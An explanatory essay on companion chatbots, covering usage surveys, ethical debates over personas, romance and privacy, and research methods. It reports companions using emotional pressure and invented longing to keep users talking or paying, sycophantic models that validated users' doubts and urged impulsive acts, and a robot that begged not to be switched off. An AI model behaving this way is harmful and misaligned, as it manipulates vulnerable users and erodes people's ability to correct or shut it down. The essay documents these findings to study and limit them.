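# Companion chatbots: their ethical risks and how developers keep them from aiding harm

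## What companion chatbots are and why their ethical problems are already here

A companion chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language and engages its user emotionally, as a friend, confidant or partner. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, and the best known are Replika and Character.AI. Many people confide instead in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An assistant that someone treats as a confidant is a companion chatbot too, whatever its maker intended. The ethical debate centers on two worries, that such a chatbot may harm its user and that it may help the user harm somebody else.

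Legislators often define the term more narrowly. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) reserves it for products designed and marketed for emotional support or social interaction. The commission concludes that the distinction has little value for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features that companion and general-purpose chatbots share. That seems right about harm but is less convincing about responsibility, since a company that sells a chatbot as a romantic partner has openly chosen to invite attachment, while a company whose assistant comes to be used as a companion may never have made that choice.

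### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first widely known conversational program, ELIZA, in 1966. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and followed fixed rules to rearrange the user's words into a reply. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist, answering a complaint about the user's mother with a question about the user's family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program and knew what it was, had a few exchanges with it and then asked him to leave the room.

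The company Luka released Replika in 2017. Each user names and shapes a single artificial friend, which persists from day to day. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, instead lets users write their own characters and talk to those written by others. By then, language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it, had replaced hand-written rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company did not sell it as a friend, but people began to use it as one. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), a scan of 110 companion platforms, concluded that bonds with general-purpose tools outweighed those with dedicated products.

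Assistants have also become more like companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave the same 100 prompts to 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. They scored the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings, disclosing a made-up life or showing investment in the user. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a scale of one to ten. Another language model did the scoring, so the absolute scores are somewhat uncertain, but the choice of scorer is unlikely to explain such a steady rise over three years.

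### How a companion is built

A companion chatbot is built on a language model. The model's developer trains it on books, websites and conversations to predict the next piece of a text. The trained model can then continue any text plausibly, including one side of an intimate conversation.

The developer gives the model a persona, the character that the companion plays. In the simplest case, this is a page of instructions that the software places before every conversation, hidden from the user. The instructions give the character a name, an age, a manner of speaking, a past, and some subjects to avoid. The same model can answer as a tax adviser in one app and as a jealous boyfriend in another. A company can also train a persona into the model, which makes it harder for a user to talk the chatbot out of character.

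A language model works only on the text it is given and retains nothing between conversations, so a companion chatbot needs separate software for memory. In the trial that Kirk and colleagues ran, for example, a second model summarised each day's transcript, picking out facts about the user, preferences, emotions, advice already given and any details that the chatbot had supplied about its own identity. Weekly summaries then condensed the daily ones, and the software added the result to the instructions for the next conversation. A chatbot that invented a sister on Monday can therefore mention the same sister on Thursday. Whether a chatbot seems to remember its user also depends partly on its manner. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher, out of 100, for seeming to remember them.

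The developer then tunes the model on people's approval, collecting judgements of which of two replies they prefer, or which replies they mark with a thumbs-up, and adjusting the model to make the preferred kind more probable. The people judging usually see one reply or a short exchange, while a companion's user may talk to it every day for a year. Kirk and colleagues attribute much of the problem to this mismatch, since a model trained on first impressions learns whatever pleases at first. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its replies less truthful or its advice worse.

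The last part is the app, which includes the avatar, voice, notifications, subscription, age check, filters, and link to a crisis line. JCOTS lists four design features that researchers associate with emotional harm: sycophancy, human-like presentation, features that prolong conversation, and weak ways of ending it. Sycophancy comes largely from tuning. Human-like presentation comes from the persona and the app together, and the other two can come from either the persona or the app. A company that fixes one part may therefore leave problems in another.

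### Who controls which part

A single companion chatbot may be the work of two companies. The model developer trains the language model, choosing its training text, its tuning and the kinds of request it declines. The app operator runs the product, which includes writing the persona, designing the memory, deciding whether to admit children and keeping the records of what users wrote. OpenAI does both jobs for ChatGPT.

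When the developer and the operator are separate, their powers depend on how the operator obtained the model. If the operator rents access, each message passes through the developer's computers. The developer can look for abuse there and cut the operator off, though it generally knows little about the person typing. Other operators download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and this gives them almost all the practical control. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, says that cheap techniques can remove such a model's trained refusals, that the operator can switch off any extra monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch weaknesses discovered later.

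On a platform like Character.AI, the user who wrote the character is also involved. By contrast, one company controls every layer of a general-purpose assistant, but if nobody there set out to offer a companion, it may be nobody's job to decide how the companion should behave.

### How many people use them

The most detailed British figures come from Kirk and colleagues, who surveyed 2,028 adults before their trial, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

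In that survey, 68% of the participants who reported any use of AI for companionship had used a general-purpose assistant, and 5% had used a dedicated companion product. A caption in the AI Security Institute's account of the survey confirms that the percentages refer to this group and that participants could give several answers. Since 33% of adults had sought company from any AI, about 22% of British adults had used an assistant in this way and fewer than 2% had used a dedicated product.

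American figures are lower. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. In the breakdown in Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, the two rarest of the nine uses listed. (The 14% that JCOTS quotes looks like the sum of the two, which counts some people twice.) Among adults under 30, one in five seek emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The gap between these figures and the British third must be partly due to the question, since Kirk and colleagues combined three purposes and Pew asked about each separately. It may also be partly due to the sample, since Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay, and those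 people probably use AI more than other people do.

In the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 31% of regular users, rather than of all adults, report using language models for personal and emotional support, which includes help with decisions.

Estimates for teenagers vary even more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI*. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by the children's online safety advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported that 72% of teenagers had used an "AI companion" at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media told respondents that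 using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count. A teenager who had once joked with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered yes to that survey and still told Pew that he had never sought emotional support from a chatbot.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) also covers younger children, with a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. That quarter is roughly 8% of all the children surveyed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. Nearly two-thirds of some 5,500 pupils used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when distressed. But the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases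 Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the pupils came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, so they are not a nationally representative sample.

A cautious estimate is that between a tenth and a third of adults in these two countries have sought emotional support or company from a chatbot, and that most of them used a product that wasn't marketed for that purpose.

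### Two kinds of harm

The first kind affects the user. It includes emotional dependence, which means relying on the chatbot so much that losing it causes distress or that it takes the place of other people. It also includes chatbots agreeing with a user's delusions or encouraging suicide. JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbot use within a year, and that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025.

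The second kind falls on other people, when a user carries out a violent attack, makes a weapon or breaks into somebody's computer with the chatbot's help. A companion that steers a lonely person towards friends arguably acts in that person's interest. But here the user is the one doing harm, so a companion that refuses to help with a poison, or an operator that reports a conversation to the police, acts against the user's wishes to protect a stranger. These measures also reduce the user's privacy and trust.

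Someone in despair may be planning suicide, planning to kill someone else, or both, and may tell the chatbot in a single conversation. Reporting the plan to the police then conflicts with helping the user, because a user who expects a report may stop confiding when a good answer could have helped.

### Why present systems are enough

Neither harm requires a machine that is conscious or smarter than any human. People respond socially to fluent text even when they know a machine wrote it, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. At the end of a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, though most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. The researchers did not assign people to these two groups at random, so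 the comparison does not prove that the bond grew with use. During a Character.AI outage, the AI Security Institute found that posts in a Reddit community for the service's users rose to more than thirty times the usual hourly rate. Many of the posters described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. People who post in such a forum are likely to be the most attached users, so the surge is weak evidence about ordinary users.

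A companion app that runs on a general-purpose model inherits the technical knowledge a user would need to harm others, including what the model has learned about chemistry, biology and computer code. The persona is a layer of instructions that removes none of this knowledge. The AI Security Institute found that by 2025 every advanced model it tested beat human experts on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to the new models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out real help to novices attempting biological weapons. A would-be attacker gains from any adviser who knows more than he does, even one who knows less than an expert.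 Few human confidants could correct a laboratory procedure, but a companion chatbot can be both confidant and technical adviser unless its developer and operator prevent it.

Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more at the start of 2026, so even a rare harm can affect many people. A harm that affected one weekly user in 100,000 would reach at least 7,000 people, and a tester who read a thousand conversations would probably never see it.

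### The case that this is a familiar worry

A sceptic can answer that every new medium has raised similar fears. Parents and commentators worried about the effects of novels, comic books, radio, television and video games, and much of the damage they predicted never came. Television viewers have long felt that they know presenters personally, a one-sided bond that the sociologists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named a parasocial relationship in 1956. Libraries and search engines also held plenty of dangerous knowledge before any chatbot did.

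Some of the newest figures fit this view. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that only 11% of teenage users enjoy AI "a lot", and that 4% of young people name ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, compared with 32% of teenagers for YouTube. Pupils who turn to AI in distress report worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts, but Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the chatbot adds to the distress or the distress leads pupils to use the chatbot. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that 39% of American adults think chatbots do more to hurt lonely people who use them, while 19% think they do more to help, but a survey of opinion cannot show which group is right.

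The analogy is weakest in that the older media had fixed content. A novel gives every reader the same words, and an editor can read them first. A companion writes new words for one person, based on what that person has confided, usually with nobody else reading them. This is a good reason to expect a different effect, but it doesn't prove there is one. JCOTS concedes that there is little evidence so far of a causal link across whole populations. It argues for legislation anyway, saying that waiting for conclusive science about social media left people unprotected for years. That argument won't persuade someone who doubts that social media did much damage.

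Collecting more cases alone will not settle the question. The world suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, so about 60,000 of 700 million users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no influence. Transcripts are more useful because they show whether the chatbot discouraged the act, ignored it or assisted. Stronger evidence would come from comparing rates of crisis among users with those among similar people who do not use chatbots, and from randomised trials that run for months and include vulnerable people. When an operator changes a persona or a memory feature overnight, its records could also show whether users' distress changes with it.

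One way to test whether chatbots add to the risk of harm to others is to compare people who attempt a difficult task with a chatbot to people who have only a search engine. If the chatbot group does no better, the sceptic is right about misuse. The AI Security Institute reports that novices with access to a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more succeeded more often. Keener participants may have done more of everything, so the gap between novices with a model and novices with only the internet is the most informative result.

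## Deciding what a companion may pretend, promise and ask for

The person who writes a companion's persona makes several moral decisions before anyone can measure the product's effects on users. These include whether the chatbot may claim feelings or act as somebody's girlfriend, and how it responds when the user wants to leave. The app operator separately decides what happens to stored conversations and how to release updates to users who have grown attached. Philosophers developed many of the arguments about these choices more than twenty years ago in discussions of robot dogs.

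### Claiming feelings and a past

Around the turn of the century Sony sold a robot dog called AIBO, which barked, whined and wagged its tail. Promotional material called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some engineers hoped that such machines would comfort lonely old people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, called that hope unethical. He argued that a pet does its owner good largely because it has experiences of its own. A robot offers only the outward signs of experience, so its owner can gain the most important benefits only by mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal. In Sparrow's view, people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. An owner who gives in to the mistake breaches that duty, and a manufacturer who encourages it acts wrongly.

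Companion companies still advertise the way Sony did. Replika's website offers a companion "who cares", and Character.AI promised "AI that feels alive" before the first wrongful-death lawsuit against it, according to *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen.

The obvious reply to Sparrow is that most users know they are talking to software. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno (2016) argues that affection for a robot pet need not be sentimental, drawing on philosophers' work about emotions towards fictional characters. A reader can weep over a novel while knowing that its heroine doesn't exist. Ruby Hornsby's doctoral thesis distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, and are therefore deluded, from those who only imagine it, and are playing a game that raises its own ethical concerns.

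Real users do not divide neatly into those who know a companion is a program and those who don't. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had had a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Four made remarks suggesting that the companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in an afterlife. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a post by a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but still worried about what would become of it if the two of them could no longer talk.

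Users who know that a companion is a machine can still be deceived by particular claims it makes. Such a claim matters if believing it would change what the user does. A companion that says it was lonely all weekend gives the user a false reason to come back sooner. An invented childhood in Leeds matters much less, because hardly anything the user does depends on it. An invented qualification is among the worst claims a persona can make by this test. Knox and colleagues note that the attorney general of Texas is investigating Character.AI and other companies for allegedly suggesting that they offer legitimate mental health care.

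Deciding what a companion should say about its own consciousness is harder, because a confident denial may also go beyond the evidence. Knox and colleagues want companions to avoid expressing fear or suffering by default, but make an exception for designers who sincerely believe that their system deserves moral protection. They suggest that a companion could reassure its user that it feels no distress while offline. A designer can defend that reassurance whether or not the model is conscious, because a language model does no computing for a conversation between messages.

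### Whether a one-sided bond can be friendship

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to emotional bonds with machines even when the users aren't deceived. In *Alone Together* (2011), she argued that machines which act as if they care offer companionship without the demands of friendship, and that people who get used to this come to expect less of one another.

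The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* makes a related argument, that friends must care about each other and an AI cannot care about anyone. It adds that an AI that did acquire the capacity to care would be its user's slave, and that slavery is incompatible with good friendship. This second argument has some force against companion products in particular, because their users can silence, edit or delete them at will.

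The philosopher John Danaher has given the best-known defence of robot friendship. In a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he set out the objection that Aristotle's highest kind of friendship needs shared values and concerns, honest self-presentation and a measure of equality, and that a robot seems to have none of these. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he answers that it is reasonable to think a robot could meet this standard. Nobody can look into a friend's mind, so people judge a friend's sincerity from what Danaher calls "certain consistent performances" (quoted in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*). If such performances are enough in a human being, he argues, it would be arbitrary to reject them in a robot.

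Danaher's argument is weakest where it infers a mind from performance. A human friend's kindness is good evidence of care because we know of no simpler explanation for years of it. A companion chatbot's kindness has a simpler explanation, which is that it is following written instructions to be kind. The same model would act coldly the next morning if somebody rewrote them. The argument therefore applies better to a machine whose manner nobody had specified than to a commercial persona.

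Other defenders set a lower standard for friendship. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, reject the requirement that friends must have the right feelings. Ryland's *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* treats friendship as a matter of degree, so that people can already have some of it with a robot, and holds that this view avoids the charge of deception. Danaher adds that robots that fall short of the ideal could still fill lesser roles and support friendships between people. These positions are reasonable, but they support only modest claims. They don't justify advertising a companion "who cares", because whether it cares is what is in dispute.

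A designer doesn't have to settle what friendship is. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that the user's perception of a relationship gives it significance, whether or not the AI returns the feeling. What a companion promises therefore matters more than whether it is called a friend. Companions are well placed to promise "I will always be here", but operators are poorly placed to keep that promise, since the company may go bankrupt or replace the model.

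### Playing a romantic partner

The case for allowing romance rests on the autonomy of adults. They may read erotica or play dating games, and telling a chatbot they love it does not directly harm anyone else. There is also evidence of short-term relief from loneliness, which the next section weighs. Among Chen and Hiniker's participants, one woman who dates only women chose male companions to try the experience. Some practised communication skills, and some said the relationship gave them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. A ban would take all this away from people, many of whom turned to a chatbot because nobody else was available.

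Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what that person wants to want. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit satisfies the first desire but works against the second. A companion that supplies affection on demand may do the same to someone who hopes to find a human partner. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants lost interest in human romance, and one compared her dependence on her companion to taking drugs. Character.AI has hosted a character named as a "possessive boyfriend", so users may even ask for companions that behave harmfully.

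Possessiveness is an example of what Knox and colleagues call attachment anxiety, one of four traits they examine in detail. The other three are a relationship with no natural end, the risk that the product will be withdrawn, and a tendency to make users feel protective of the machine. They present the links from these traits to harm as hypotheses to test, so a designer should treat the list as things to look for.

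The hardest question here is whether a user who depends on a companion can still freely consent to using it. A new user agrees to use the product before he is attached to it. Six months later he agrees again each time he opens the app, but by then his attachment is part of why he agrees. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants broke up with their companions, and five of the seven went back. The sample was small and many participants were recruited from online communities of users, so this is weak evidence of how common going back is. Going back also doesn't by itself show that a user didn't choose freely, since people go back to human partners too.

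Attachment alone can't invalidate consent, or it would invalidate consent within marriage too. But a spouse is also attached, whereas a chatbot's operator can run experiments on a million users to find out what keeps them from leaving, and it earns money when they stay. Consent is most doubtful when the company has deliberately strengthened the attachment to obtain it. This is a reason to restrict what operators do before restricting what adults may choose. Restricting operators is also less open to the charge of paternalism, because a rule against manipulation doesn't tell users whom or what to love.

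Kirk and colleagues put this problem at the centre of their proposal for "socioaffective alignment". Over a long relationship, a system changes the user's goals, which work on aligning AI usually treats as fixed. It also changes the judgement with which the user rates it, so high satisfaction is weak evidence that it serves the user well. The researchers describe three conflicts within the user: between present and future well-being, between the user's own choices and the system's influence, and between companionship with AI and ties to other people. They want systems to help users notice patterns they would reject on reflection, and sometimes to make help harder to get so that users don't lose their own abilities.

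The proposal is clear about what has gone wrong when a companion pleases users but leaves them worse off. It gives less guidance on how to recognise undue influence in a particular conversation, and Kirk and colleagues concede that autonomy is hard to measure in practice. An operator could partly address this by asking new users, before any bond forms, how much time they want to spend with the companion and whether they hope to meet someone. It could then hold the companion to those answers and let users change them only after a day's delay.

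### Asking the user to stay, or to pay

Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Goodbyes are a good place to look for it, because the user has just said he wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines these moments.

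Some people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer data sets. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in the longest ones, so a companion has the most chances to try to keep its most engaged users from leaving.

The researchers then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then sending a farewell from a prepared list. Two of the researchers read the replies to these farewells and marked those that used emotional pressure. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public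 benefit corporation. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31%.

To test whether pressure to stay works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion and then choose one of three farewells. The companion gave a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange, with a slightly cooler neutral reply than in the first, and rated out of 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

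| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs him | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
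| Says it has one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger led people to write more after all five. Three-quarters of those who kept talking repeated that they wanted to go, many of them politely. The hint of untold news worked as well after five minutes of acquaintance as after fifteen. It was the most effective tactic and the only one people did not punish, so an operator that waits for complaints will probably never hear about it.

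The effects are small in absolute terms. The study reports up to 14 times more messages, but the baseline is a fifth of a message, and the largest gain in time is 82 seconds. Some of that gain is built into the tactic, because participants had to reply to hear the "one more thing". The participants were paid adults who had just met the chatbot, so the results don't show how repeated pressure affects people over months or how it affects teenagers. For the audit, the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users write many of the characters on these platforms, so some of the clinging lines may come from a character's author. The study doesn't show whether operators wrote the tactics or the models learned them in training. But Flourish shows that a companion can do without them, and an operator that reads its own logs can remove them whatever their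 origin.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, explains why attached users might find such lines harder to resist. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they also want to comfort anyone who seems to be suffering. A companion that pleads not to be left alone appeals to both motives, so leaving means both giving up comfort and abandoning someone in need. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this account: people left a small robot switched on more often when it had begged them not to turn it off. The goodbye experiment fits less well, because guilt did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas predicts that the effect will grow with attachment, but this still needs testing on people who have used a companion for months.

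Researchers have studied payment less, although every app in the audit except Flourish sold paid extras. A customer can see that a shop assistant who recommends the more expensive coat has an interest in the sale. The operator's interest is harder to see when a companion speaks as a friend and says that it longs to send a photograph but that photographs need a subscription. The claim about longing is also false, and this kind of falsehood matters most because it gives the user a reason to spend money.

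### Keeping what users confide

A companion that remembers what users tell it has to store their secrets. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a Brazilian man, had confided in his girlfriend and seen the secret spread among his friends. He felt safer with a chatbot because he thought that, to a large company, he was only one person in the countryside. The chatbot would not gossip to his friends, but the company's record is permanent unless somebody deletes it, and software can search it for whatever might persuade him. Claypool argues that the business model rewards companies for drawing out as much sensitive information as they can. Knox and colleagues expect intimate knowledge of a user to make companions more persuasive than other chatbots, though this too is a hypothesis.

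Agreeing to a privacy policy, the usual defence, is weak consent on an ordinary website and weaker here, because the product's design draws attention away from the company receiving the information. The user believes he is confiding in Luna, but Luna is a persona with no control over the company's servers. If Luna says a secret will stay between them, that promise also covers engineers, advertisers, courts and, in some cases, the police, none of whom have agreed to it.

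Deleting everything would also do some harm. Another participant stopped telling his companion about quarrels with his mother because its memory kept failing and he would have had to explain the whole history again. Privacy also conflicts with protecting users. Knox and colleagues want operators to watch for signs such as social withdrawal, which requires a person or program to read the conversations.

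### Changing or withdrawing a companion

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, shortly after Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Users described something like grief, and within weeks Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Whatever Luka's motives, the removal made the product safer for some users and hurt others badly.

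OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some users mourned the old model, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The move to GPT-5 was mainly a product upgrade, but it was also partly protective. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o and afterwards admitted that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

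De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts from before and after each change. Both changes provoked anger, but Replika's brought more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health, probably because its users felt closer to their companion. In surveys, they rated their relationship with it as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. ChatGPT's users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Forum posts overrepresent the most upset users, and people may not mourn as much as they expect to. Still, Chen and Hiniker heard much the same from people who had lived through updates. One woman wondered whether her companion was still himself afterwards, or another model that had inherited his memories.

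This doesn't mean that operators should leave a harmful feature in place. Stopping a dangerous drug can also cause withdrawal symptoms, so doctors reduce the dose gradually where there is time. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparison with what a more responsible design would have done. By that definition, removing a feature overnight can harm users even when the decision to remove it is right. They recommend that operators publish a plan for ending the product when they launch it, including ways to export the companion or transfer it to another organisation.

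They also suggest writing an ending into the relationship. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could likewise become more independent and move on, which might spare its user the guilt of deleting it. But this departure would be another fiction, and one the user may not have asked for. If a company closes a server and the user believes the companion chose to leave, the user may feel rejected.

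Users' grief can also give an operator a reason to keep a product it ought to withdraw. Knox and colleagues call the extreme case the "empathic shutdown problem", in which people may care about an AI so much that they refuse to switch it off even though they believe it is dangerous. A mild commercial version occurred when attached users persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it.

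### The options and what they cost

For each choice a designer can be strict, permissive or somewhere in between, and every position has a price.

| Choice | Strict | Intermediate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings and life story | Claims neither. Users lose warmth and harmless fiction. | Plays a character that the user has set up, claims no suffering or qualifications, and answers truthfully when sincerely asked. The model will sometimes misjudge sincerity. | Stays in character always. Some users will believe it and act on false reasons. |
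| Romance | Refuses. Adults lose a free choice, and the most attached may move to less careful products. | Allows it for adults within limits they set at the start. Age checks cost privacy, and limits cost revenue. | Allows it without limits. Dependence may grow unnoticed. |
| Staying and paying | Says a plain goodbye and leaves all selling to the app. The operator loses some minutes and sales. | Lets the companion mention paid features without emotional appeals. Users may still take an advertisement for a friend's advice. | Pleads, teases and sells in character. Users lose control of their time and money. |
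| Secrets | Keeps them only on the user's device, or briefly. The companion forgets more, and the operator can't see a crisis. | Stores them for memory alone, and lets the user read and delete them. A breach or a court order can still expose them. | Uses them for training and advertising. Users who thought they were confiding in a friend have been informing a company. |
| Change and withdrawal | Keeps old versions running. The operator pays for them, and known faults remain. | Gives notice and keeps the companion's name, memories and manner where it can. Dangerous behaviour lasts longer. | Changes overnight. Attached users may grieve. |

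The plain goodbye is the easiest of these decisions. The operator gives up a minute or so of a user's attention, and the user misses nothing that participants in the experiments enjoyed. Romance is much less clear, because strict rules burden the users they are meant to protect, some of whom have few other sources of affection. The intermediate position seems best for adults, provided that the operator enforces the limits those users chose. The decision about secrets depends on whether the operator can respond competently to a crisis, because otherwise reading users' confidences for safety exposes them without protecting them.

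Withdrawal is the only case where the right option depends on the circumstances. An operator that finds its companion encouraging suicide should stop that behaviour the same day, and can explain and apologise afterwards. Users can reasonably expect weeks of warning before a change of tone or a switch to a cheaper model.

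## Finding out whether a companion helps or harms its users

An operator can decide how its companion talks without knowing how the conversations will affect people. Users' ratings are weak evidence, so researchers have run randomised trials, in which chance decides who talks to which chatbot, or to none. The results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the researchers measured different things and compared the chatbot with different alternatives. In one set of experiments, 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot eased loneliness about as well as talking to a person. In a much larger trial, a month of daily personal conversations with a chatbot left people lonelier than those who carried on as usual.

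### Choosing what to measure

Trials usually measure loneliness, the feeling of lacking company, which many people who spend their days alone don't have. Most use some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire with up to 20 items. In the shortest version, people rate how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each answer scores from 1 to 3, so totals run from 3 to 9.

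Time with other people should be measured separately from loneliness, for example by counting meals eaten alone. Crédoc, a French research institute, found that people who turn to AI for emotional support have busier social lives than average but still feel lonely. A companion could also replace a man's dinners with friends without making him feel any lonelier, and a loneliness scale would not show the loss.

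Mood can change within minutes, so researchers ask about it just before and after a conversation. Emotional dependence takes longer to appear, and researchers look for it with questionnaires about whether users feel distressed when they are away from the chatbot. Some researchers also measure problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. An operator that tracks only mood will miss these problems and conclude that almost any friendly chatbot is good for people.

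The size of a trial limits how small an effect it can detect. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the loneliness ranking to above 54% of people. That person might never notice the change, but it matters across millions of users. A simple trial with n people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 × √(2/n) SD, which is 0.06 SD with 4,000 people per group and 0.4 SD with 90. Measuring everyone beforehand lowers these figures somewhat. Even so, a small trial that finds no effect has usually ruled out only a large one.

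### Why heavy users are a poor guide

People who talk to chatbots about their lives tend to be lonelier than people who don't. Researchers in Hamburg found this, especially among men and young people, in an online survey of nearly 3,300 adults, according to *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025). As with the distressed pupils in the Jed Foundation's survey, loneliness could have led to chatbot use, or chatbot use to loneliness. A divorce or a move to a new city could also have led to both.

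Among people who already use companion chatbots, use is only weakly linked to loneliness. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, longer sessions went with more loneliness, but the correlation was only 0.10, meaning the two shared 1% of their variation. How often people used the chatbot had no clear link to loneliness. Neuroticism, a proneness to worry and low mood, had a correlation of 0.53 with loneliness, or 28% of the variation. A trait so strongly related to loneliness can easily create or hide a link between loneliness and chatbot use.

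Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from companions. This helps identify which users to monitor, but these people already had reasons to feel worse before they used a companion, so the companion may not be the cause.

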